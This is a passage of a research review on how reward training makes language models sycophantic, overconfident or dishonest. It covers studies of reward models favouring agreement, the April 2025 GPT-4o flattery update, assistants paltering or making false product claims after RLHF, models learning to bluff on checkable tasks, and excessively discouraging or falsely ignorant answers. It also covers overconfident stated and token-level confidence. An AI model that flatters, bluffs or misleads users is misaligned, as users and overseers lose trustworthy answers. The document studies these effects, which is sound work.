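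Developers can also apply a reward model without retraining anything, through best-of-N selection, in which they generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues proved a similar theorem for this method, with N in place of β. If every agreeing answer outscored every correcting one, a model that agreed 5% of the time would return an agreeing answer 56% of the time with N = 16, because that is the chance that at least one of the 16 answers agrees.

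### Which rater biases matter

Shapira and colleagues connect the reward back to the raters by looking at pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer, the only pairs that can create a gap between the two groups. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average these across all such pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the mean reward gap is positive exactly when this average is positive.

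Raters can choose agreement in most comparisons even when the average log-odds favour correction. Suppose they prefer nine in ten agreeing answers to corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that they prefer it only 1% of the time. They then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward favours correction. Raters who mildly prefer agreement but strongly penalise its worst cases may therefore not make a model agree more, at least when training optimises the reward only weakly.

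Real preferences won't fit the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that the conclusion still holds if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. If win rates on mixed pairs stay between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's estimates of them are off by 2 percentage points on average, an average bias of 0.22 in log-odds is enough. That is equivalent to choosing the agreeing answer about 56% of the time.

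They suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. Agreement may seem kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same false belief and choose the answer that looks right. In the second case, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, so they conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent rating does.

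The Meta figures partly fit this conjecture, because the strongest preference for unwarranted agreement was in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts. But the three datasets also differ in their questions, raters and instructions. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves, and the corresponding gap was small. To test the conjecture, an experiment would have to give the same answers to both kinds of rater.

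### Tests of the theory

Shapira and colleagues tested three open reward models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or, after the model's first answer, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first, then compared the two sets' average scores.

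The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar across the three reward models, and slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer. Correcting answers therefore scored higher on most prompts, but on a large minority these reward models would have trained a model to repeat the user's mistake. This may be how a weak overall preference for agreement can still make a model repeat mistakes, since training responds to the difference in reward between the two answers on each prompt, not only to the average across prompts.

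Next, they split the prompts by whether the gap favoured agreement or correction, and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second. They also found that a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

The best-of-N result is good evidence that the gap measured on one model's answers predicts what happens to another model's answers. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because the same reward model both measured the gap and selected the answers. The figure of 30 to 40% is also uncertain, because the two instructions could have changed the answers' style as well as their agreement with the user, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. A few questions had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user suggests that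 the model's favourite colour is blue.

Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that optimisation could make a single system agree with users more in some ways and less in others. Best-of-N selection with Claude 2's reward model made answers less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model increasingly praised arguments that users said they liked, and increasingly went along with users who attributed a poem to the wrong poet. The theorem allows for this, because the gap can be positive for one kind of agreement and negative for another.

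They also tested how well the reward model could filter out sycophantic replies. They told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were still sycophantic. With an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth, the figure was about 25%, because the model had produced no truthful reply to some misconceptions.

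### Agreement without human raters

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning. Huang and Cai (*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2026) traced sycophancy much further back in training by testing 741 versions of 30 open models, saved at different stages. They gave each version a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They then inserted a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", as though the model had already given it. A simulated user either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

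The measure is how much more often the model dropped its verdict after the opposing opinion than after the neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, this figure rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when its developers introduced text containing instructions in the middle of pretraining. K2-Horizon 3.7B already deferred to users in its first available version. Apertus 8B mostly resisted until supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Its figure then rose from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 of the models, all training stages after pretraining together changed the figure by a median of 11 points, raising it in some and lowering it in others.

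Human approval can't have created agreement that was there before any human feedback. This suits the reweighting formula, in which reward only changes the frequency of answers that the base model already gives. It does mean that a sycophantic model is not proof of biased raters. (Huang and Cai inserted both verdicts for every story, so some of the changes corrected a bad verdict.)

Later training had more influence on which questions led a model to give in to the user. For Tülu-3 8B, using the version saved after training on preference comparisons to predict the released model's pattern removed 85% of the error left by predictions that ignored user pressure. Using a sibling model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%. Two models with the same average sycophancy may therefore fail on quite different questions.

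Replacing the raters with an AI judge may not help either. Shapira and colleagues argue that their results support using feedback from explicit rules or other models, which could avoid the raters' biases. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how a judge can acquire a similar bias from its instructions. They asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

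Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each set of criteria, and trained a counterpart on criteria that favoured the opposite of the value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts. The gap had been 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500, so it grew with optimisation, as the theory predicts. The final gap was still small, even though the 20 values had been picked because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

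### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

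In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

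A simple calculation shows how changing the weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores corrections one point above agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement two points above corrections. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the total favours corrections by 0.4 points. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the total favours agreement by 0.2 points, so optimisation pushes the model towards agreement even though neither signal has changed.

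OpenAI's tests before the launch did not catch the problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' response. The user trial relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, which measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to flatter would tend to do well in the trial too.

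The episode fits the theory but isn't a controlled test. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that fresher data and better use of memory may also have contributed. It gives no results for the same update without the thumbs signal. It has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block launches over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

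### Penalising agreement

Biased raters are hard to fix at the source, although developers could choose them differently or try schemes such as the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards honest answers that nobody can check. Shapira and colleagues instead propose correcting the reward. Whenever the user's view is false, they subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses it. The penalty for a given prompt is

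λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if this is negative. In the earlier example, where agreeing answers scored one point more and β was 1, the penalty is one point. It cancels the advantage exactly, and the model goes on agreeing 50% or 5% of the time, as it did before training.

They prove that the model trained with this penalty is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all models that agree with users no more often than the base model does. The penalty doesn't change how the reward ranks agreeing answers against one another, or correcting answers against one another. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts, which holds the average agreement rate at its starting level.

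The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that existed before RLHF. A base model that gave in to users half the time would still do so. This is a serious limitation if Huang and Cai are right about how early the behaviour appears.

Penalizing agreement also requires a reliable way to detect it, which could be another language model, a small classifier or a probe of the model's activations. Agreement is easy to detect when an answer begins "Yes, you're right", but much harder when the answer just omits an objection. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, training may produce answers that endorse the user's view in ways the detector misses. Someone must also know which users are wrong, because otherwise the penalty will teach the model to disagree with people who are right.

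Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who in 2024 reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty keeps more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one would.

### How sycophantic are current models?

Models were still sycophantic in late 2026, but the rates vary too much between models and tests for a single figure to describe them. *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes the broadest study of the trend. Two Stanford researchers repeated the original prompts from earlier papers on 50 well-known quirks of language models, using 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Almost half of the quirks had practically disappeared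 in newer models, but three, including sycophancy, had grown stronger.

Progress has also been uneven within companies. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared successive generations of Google's Gemini models and found that sycophancy got worse with generation 2.5. Another language model wrote most of the study's 350 prompts, so the results may differ in real conversations.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% for the most resistant model to 47.88% for the least. It averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message increased the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.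 The newest models tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, already have successors.

Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. "Wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common, so training a model to agree less may have a downside. Despite the reported improvement, Sonnet 5 usually switched to the user's suggested answer, right or wrong, in the test by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, though Sonnet 4.6 may have done so more often.

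BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports that UNESCO and University College London found that popular models quickly abandoned established climate facts when users objected.

Models can give way to users at the same rate for different reasons. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates models that give way because they lack the relevant knowledge from those that have it and give way anyway. Lack of knowledge explained most of a small Llama model's failures, while a small Qwen model mostly gave way despite having the knowledge, and a GPT model did some of each. Better training on facts might help the Llama model but would do little for the Qwen model.

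How the user presents a mistake also matters. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), researchers gave models exercises along with a wrong suggestion, presented in one of three ways. Two of these lowered performance by 7% and 11% relative to the models' normal scores. The third, which supported the suggestion with a wrong answer that another model, usually a strong one, had produced, lowered it by 34%. Every model did worse, and some of the best at the exercises, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, were among the most vulnerable to the third kind. A tendency to please users can't easily explain why another model's argument lowered performance so much more than the other suggestions, so part of the problem may be that models are poor at spotting errors in plausible arguments.

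## How does reward teach a model to claim more than it knows?

Reward can also distort a model's claims when the user has given no opinion. The simplest case is a question the model can't answer, where a guess might earn reward and "I don't know" earns none.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that under this scoring, "I don't know" is never a model's best answer. If someone asks for a stranger's birthday, a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and it may still score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains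 invented facts.

One remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with credence p in its best answer can expect

p − (1 − p)λ

points from giving it, so answering pays only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 3 points, this threshold is 75%. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and a model that is 70% sure loses 0.2. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and any guess is worth making. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses these payoffs as a training reward. Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to adopt them too, and to state the threshold in the instructions, because otherwise a model can't know how cautious to be.

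OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse the order.

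Some of these errors start in pretraining, before reward training begins. Kalai and colleagues show that this happens even if every sentence in the training data is true, because arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Developers could later train the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but they have little reason to when scoring never rewards that answer.

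This argument is about which answers are rewarded, and doesn't by itself show that reward training made any particular model guess. Song, Shi and Zhao, cited in Bottman and Oblomkov's *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), provide some more direct evidence. They found that reinforcement learning made models less willing to decline unanswerable maths problems. Adding such problems to the training, and rewarding models for declining them, restored that willingness.

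A student who guesses in an exam doesn't mislead the examiner, because both know the answer isn't necessarily what the student believes. But someone who asks a chatbot a question can't tell that the answer is a guess unless the wording shows it. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. This difference was too small to help a reader much, because 40.2% of the unhedged answers were wrong. When a question left out who or what it was about, so that the model had to guess what the user meant, only 5.7% of answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption.

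### Shopping assistants that promise too much

Reward can also lead a model to contradict information it has been given. Liang and colleagues showed this with simulated shopping conversations in which a customer chooses between three products but sees only their prices. The assistant has a list of each product's features, and the customer asks about a feature they need, such as an OLED screen on a television.

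The researchers focused on the cheapest product, because a customer would be happiest to find the feature there. They made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. The assistant's list showed that the product had the feature in one version, showed that it lacked the feature in another, and had no information about the feature in the third. They then compared two small models before and after RLHF aimed at user satisfaction. The table shows how often each model claimed that the product had the feature. The odds ratios, calculated from these percentages, are the factors by which training multiplied the odds of that claim.

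| Model | Assistant's information | Before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Feature unknown | 20.9 | 84.5 | 21 |
| Llama-3-8B | Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 16 |
| Llama-3-8B | Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Feature unknown | 22.3 | 79.1 | 13 |
| Llama-2-7B | Feature absent | 18.8 | 70.9 | 11 |
| Llama-2-7B | Feature present | 76.5 | 94.5 | 5 |

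Having the correct information did little to stop the models from making false claims. After training, Llama-3-8B told customers that the product had the feature in about two-thirds of the cases where its own list showed that it didn't.

Liang and colleagues stress that the effect was significantly larger when the feature was unknown, which fits Kunda's view that people need some room to justify the conclusion they want. But the odds ratio was still 16 when clear evidence contradicted the claim, which is much harder to reconcile with that view. The pattern is closer to what the RLHF reweighting formula predicts if a positive claim receives roughly the same reward bonus whatever the facts are, because an equal bonus multiplies the odds by an equal factor.

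The raters had a reason to give that bonus, since a customer who has just heard that the cheap television has everything they want will be satisfied at first and disappointed only when it arrives. The share of answers with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. Liang and colleagues report that, in related work, misalignment fell drastically when raters saw a simulation of what happened next before giving feedback.

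An answer can mislead without stating anything false, so counting false claims misses part of the problem. In one example, a customer insisted on OLED, but the assistant's list didn't give the panel type of two televisions. Before RLHF, the model said the type was unspecified. After RLHF, it said these televisions "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which are well-known selling points of OLED screens.

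Liang and colleagues call a true statement that misleads by leaving something out "paltering". In the shopping conversations, paltering increased by 57.8% after RLHF, and unverified claims increased by 55.6%. Their estimate of the loss to customers from an answer with paltering also rose, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from an unverified claim hardly changed. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, RLHF increased paltering and unverified claims by less than 10% each.

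A language model labelled these subtler behaviours. Its labels matched the human majority in 70 to 90% of cases, but people given the same task barely agreed with one another, so the figures for paltering are less reliable than those for plain claims about a feature.

### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang and colleagues argue that RLHF had left the models' knowledge intact and made them less committed to reporting it. To measure this, they took the model's internal belief, p, from its first-token probability on a multiple-choice question about each feature. They recorded its claim to the customer as y, with 1 for "has the feature" and 0 for "doesn't". Their Bullshit Index is

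BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. (The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth.) If claims follow beliefs closely, the index is near 0. It is also near 0 for a systematic liar, who consistently claims the opposite of what they believe. It is near 1 if claims have little to do with beliefs. RLHF raised the index from 0.379 to 0.665, which means that the strength of the correlation fell from about 0.62 to 0.34.

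The large fall doesn't necessarily mean the model has become indifferent to its beliefs. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims a feature whenever its belief is above 0.5. Its index is 0.13. If training lowers the cutoff to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, although the model's beliefs still completely determine its claims. A correlation shrinks when one answer becomes very common, so the index can't distinguish a model that ignores its beliefs from one that now says yes on very little evidence. Windschitl and colleagues considered a similar explanation for wishful predictions.

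The measure of belief also has problems. Kim and Kang found that the probability a model gives to an answer can depend heavily on the text before it, and a multiple-choice question is very different from a chat with a customer. RLHF also changes token probabilities directly, so a gap between the two measurements could partly reflect a less accurate measure of belief. The same method gave indices of 0.952 for GPT-4o mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but these figures are hard to use because the researchers included only cases in which the product had a known flaw, which leaves beliefs little room to vary. The correlations they list also don't match the indices (a correlation of −0.48 would give an index of 0.52).

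The table of claims is therefore better evidence than the index, because it shows that training made the models assert things that contradicted their own information, whatever their internal state was.

### When bluffing pays better than trying

In the shopping experiment, a more careful rater could have looked the feature up. In other cases, even a careful trainer can check only one of the two possible answers. Suppose a model has to decide whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the program fails, the trainer can run the program and confirm the bug. If it answers "correct", tests can't confirm this, because a program can pass them all and still have a bug. A trainer who rewards "correct" will therefore sometimes reward the model for approving a buggy program.

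Bottman and Oblomkov worked out when this teaches a model to bluff. On a buggy program whose bug the tests miss, "correct" earns a certain payment b. "Buggy" earns r if the model's failing input works, which happens with probability p, and nothing otherwise. The bluff is therefore worth b and the honest attempt is worth pr on average, so honesty should survive when

pr/b > 1.

Their training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times, then reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If k out of n answers are bluffs, the expected margins over that average are

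bluff: ((n − k)/n) × (b − pr)
honest attempt: (k/n) × (pr − b).

Suppose a bluff earns b = 0.6 and p = 0.77. If r is 0.621, an honest attempt earns pr = 0.48 on average, which is less than a bluff earns (pr/b = 0.80). In a group of eight answers with two bluffs, each bluff scores about 0.09 above the group average and each honest attempt about 0.03 below it, so training makes bluffs more common. If r is 0.831, an honest attempt earns 0.64 on average, the ratio is 1.07, and training makes honest attempts more common.

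Bottman and Oblomkov used these payoffs to train a model with 3 billion parameters on logic puzzles, in which it had to decide whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. The bluff was to claim, without a valid proof, that the statement follows. The honest answer was to say that it doesn't follow and give a list of everything that does, which a program could check. With the ratio at 0.80, the share of honest answers on puzzles where the statement didn't follow had fallen to about 1% after 40 training steps, and it never recovered. At 1.07, the share was 94% and 96% after 100 steps in two separate runs.

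They tested seven combinations of model and task, including code review and school maths. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, which they defined as giving 20% honest answers or fewer, and some runs slightly below 1 did not collapse either. This is impressive for a rule with no fitted constants. But the models were small, most of the limits rest on a single run, and the rule needs a success rate, which nobody can measure for most of what people ask a chatbot.

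The rule describes where a run ends better than how it begins. Training also includes programs that really are correct, and rewarding the verdict "correct" on those makes the model likelier to give it on buggy programs too. Honesty rises at a given step only if

p̃r/b > 1 + κ,

where κ is the strength of this pull and p̃ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The pull fades once the model reliably recognises the correct programs. A run just above the threshold can therefore become less honest before it recovers.

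On code, this early dip was severe. With a ratio of 1.25, one model identified 66% of buggy programs at first and none by step 30. It still identified none at step 40, but reached 39% by step 100, when training ended. A developer who looked only at the first 40 steps would have concluded that the reward had failed. Training on buggy programs alone removed the dip, but within 30 steps the model was calling every correct program buggy.

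Increasing the reward for honesty doesn't always help either, because too large a reward for finding bugs leads the model to report bugs in programs that have none. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that this should begin at a ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2 in their two code models. After 100 steps with a ratio of 2, the models still recognised 79% and 78% of the correct programs, about as many as before training, but with a ratio of 3 they recognised only 45% and 52%.

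#### Why the checker matters

An honest attempt has to receive enough reward on average, but the reward also has to depend on the quality of the attempt. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that gave honest verdicts a reward of r at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training, so both gave the same average reward at the start. On the logic puzzles, with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker lost much of their honesty and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or below.

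The checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at making them. In these runs its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which raised the ratio from 0.95 to 1.06. The model stays honest if this improvement comes before bluffs have replaced its attempts. The lottery is as likely to reward a bad attempt as a good one, so it doesn't train the model to improve, and the ratio stays below 1.

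A trainer can use this by giving a large reward for honest attempts at first, then reducing it once the model's success rate has risen enough to keep the ratio above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on harder puzzles. A model trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest in three runs, and finished at 20% to 47%. After a first phase that rewarded only answers with valid proofs or lists, the same model never fell below 67% with the same lower reward, and finished at 78% to 82%.

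#### Penalties can teach false ignorance

The same formula covers a penalty for wrong answers, but with the roles reversed, because "I don't know" now always gets the same reward. Adding the penalty λ to every reward gives "I don't know" a guaranteed λ and a right answer 1 + λ. For a model that solves 70.1% of its maths problems, declining every problem yields more reward than attempting every problem once the penalty exceeds about 2.3 points.

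When the penalty was high, Bottman and Oblomkov's 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't learn to answer the problems it could solve and decline the rest. It almost stopped answering at the ratio that corresponds to a penalty of about 9 points, although it kept answering at a penalty of about 3. Kalai and colleagues suggest the same 9-point penalty for tests with a 90% confidence threshold. That penalty may work well for scoring a finished model but badly for training a weak one.

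#### A truth signal that survives, but shifts

A model that has learned to bluff may still distinguish true statements from false ones internally. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to their puzzle model's activations before reward training, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed. The probe still separated puzzles where the statement followed from those where it didn't, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random puzzle of the first kind above a random puzzle of the second, so guessing would give 0.5.

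But the scores had shifted. With its original cutoff, the probe classified the statement as following in 55 to 98% of the puzzles where it didn't, which is the same mistake the models made in their answers. In runs that stayed honest or recovered, the probe was still right 91 to 99.6% of the time with that cutoff.

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth but have stopped reporting it. The high AUROC supports this, since a model that could no longer distinguish true from false couldn't produce it. The shift is harder to reconcile with their conclusion, because it means that training moved both the model's output and its internal signal towards the false answer. Anyone using the old cutoff to detect bluffing would have missed most cases, and could have corrected the cutoff only with new examples whose answers they already knew.

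### Reward models that favour confident wording

A model can also claim too much by overstating its confidence in an answer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced part of this to reward models. They added a confidence score between 7 and 10 to one copy of an answer and a score between 0 and 3 to another. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. Models trained with RLHF stated confidence mostly at the top of the scale, while their pre-RLHF versions used a wider range.

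Later reward models have the same problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". When X is wrong, a good reward model should score the hedged version higher, but all five significantly favoured the direct one. When only the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

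This preference has some justification. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a reward model that can't distinguish true answers from false ones could reasonably score hedged answers lower. But a language model trained on those scores can raise them by dropping the hedges without getting any more answers right, and confident wording then no longer indicates that an answer is more likely to be correct.

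Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs. One continues the reward model's training on answers with confidence scores attached, so that it learns to reward high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. In Llama3-8B, this lowered expected calibration error on school maths problems by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary RLHF, and accuracy rose slightly. The other repair leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence before scoring the answer, then adds

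2 × (score − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5),

with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence therefore pays when the answer scores better than usual, and costs something when it scores worse. Both methods still rely on the reward model to judge which answers are good, so confident errors that it likes will go on earning a bonus.

Fein and colleagues instead found the direction in reward models' activations that corresponds to hedging, and removed it. The models then favoured direct answers on questions they would have judged correctly, and hedged answers on questions they would have got wrong. This didn't work well on the preference for agreeing with users, which apparently has no single direction to remove.

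### What happened to token probabilities

Reward also affects the probabilities that researchers use to estimate a model's credence. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues reported that RLHF had generally made Llama-70B's token probabilities less well calibrated. They suggested asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, calibration error was 0.140 when they estimated probabilities from repeated answers and 0.068 when they asked the model directly. Asking for two guesses, each with a probability, reduced the error to 0.050. Stated confidence was often better calibrated in other models of the time too, though less consistently in Llama.

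Suppose a model's credence is 60% for one answer and 40% for another, and only a right answer earns a point. If it gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, it earns 0.52 points on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always gives the likelier answer, it earns 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probability of that answer towards 100%, even if the model's credence remains 60%. Pretraining instead rewards a model for matching how often each continuation appears. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the base models it tested, including very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered immediately, while many models with further training were overconfident.

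After reward training, a high token probability may only mean that the model has settled on an answer, so poorly calibrated probabilities don't prove that its credences have changed. They are still a problem for anyone who uses them to decide which answers to check.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with the released assistants built from them, using 22,267 factual questions. It counted confident errors, defined as wrong answers to which the model gave an average token probability of at least 95%. The assistants made 10 to 35 times as many as their base models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the number rose from 38 to 596.

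These multiples overstate the change, because the assistants also gave many more right answers with high probability. A fairer measure is the share of high-probability answers that were wrong. From Huang and colleagues' counts, that share was between 3 and 4% in the base models, low enough to justify their near-certainty, but between 11 and 26% in the assistants, too high to justify theirs.

Resampling doesn't expose most of these errors. When Huang and colleagues asked the assistants each question ten times with some randomness, 68.4% of the confident errors came back unchanged. A common error-detection method, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.78 in the base models but only 0.51 in the assistants, barely better than guessing.

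Reward accounts for only part of this overconfidence. Huang and colleagues followed one Llama model through successive stages of training and found that supervised fine-tuning had already narrowed its probability distribution before preference training widened the gap between its top answer and the others. The chat format also accounted for part of the increase in confident errors. Without it, the assistants they tested made fewer such errors, but still 4 to 14 times as many as their base models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a related finding that models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's.

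Huang and colleagues reduced overconfidence by limiting how far preference training can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers when the model is uncertain. In Mistral-7B, this removed up to 35.3% of the confident errors that ordinary preference training produced. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that RLVR, which uses a program that checks answers instead of human preferences, also made overconfidence worse. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) restored calibration in one RLVR-trained model with supervised fine-tuning afterwards.

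## Do models show the same biases as people when given comparable tests?

If reward affects models as wishes affect people, models should favour good outcomes in the kinds of test where people do. Researchers have looked for this by asking models to forecast good and bad outcomes, repeating experiments on political bias, and telling models to play people with political loyalties. They have found little that resembles human wishful thinking, except in some models playing a character. The largest study concluded that most models are optimistic, but its score can't distinguish optimism from pessimism.

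### Asking about success and failure separately

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short descriptions of uncertain situations, such as a student preparing for an exam after attending most of the classes. They asked models for the probability that the student would pass and, in a separate prompt, the probability that the student wouldn't. The two answers should add up to 100%. Their score for each pair is

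score = success estimate − (100 − failure estimate),

and they call a model optimistic if its average score is positive.

In the opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. A 15% chance of failure implies an 85% chance of success, so the score is 70 − 85 = −15, which counts as pessimistic.

Cho and Koshiyama tested 16 models from eight companies. Fourteen had positive scores, from 4.2 points for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7.

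The trouble is that the formula is the same as

score = success estimate + failure estimate − 100,

which doesn't change if the two estimates swap places. A model that says 70% for success and 40% for failure scores +10, but so does a model that says 40% for success and 70% for failure, which is hardly optimistic. And a model that gives a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure to a venture with even odds scores zero, although it is far too hopeful.

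This matters for the actual results. The table shows average estimates for six of the models, from a smaller set of runs.

| Model | Chance of success (%) | Chance of failure (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 |
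| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 |

GPT-5.4, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 all rated failure as more likely than success, yet Cho and Koshiyama classify them as optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge the problem for GPT-5.4-mini, which they describe as inflating both estimates. A positive score shows that a model's probabilities are incoherent and that it tends to give too much probability to whichever outcome the question mentions. This could happen without the model favouring good outcomes, either because it tends to agree with the question or because each question leads it to generate reasons why that outcome could happen.

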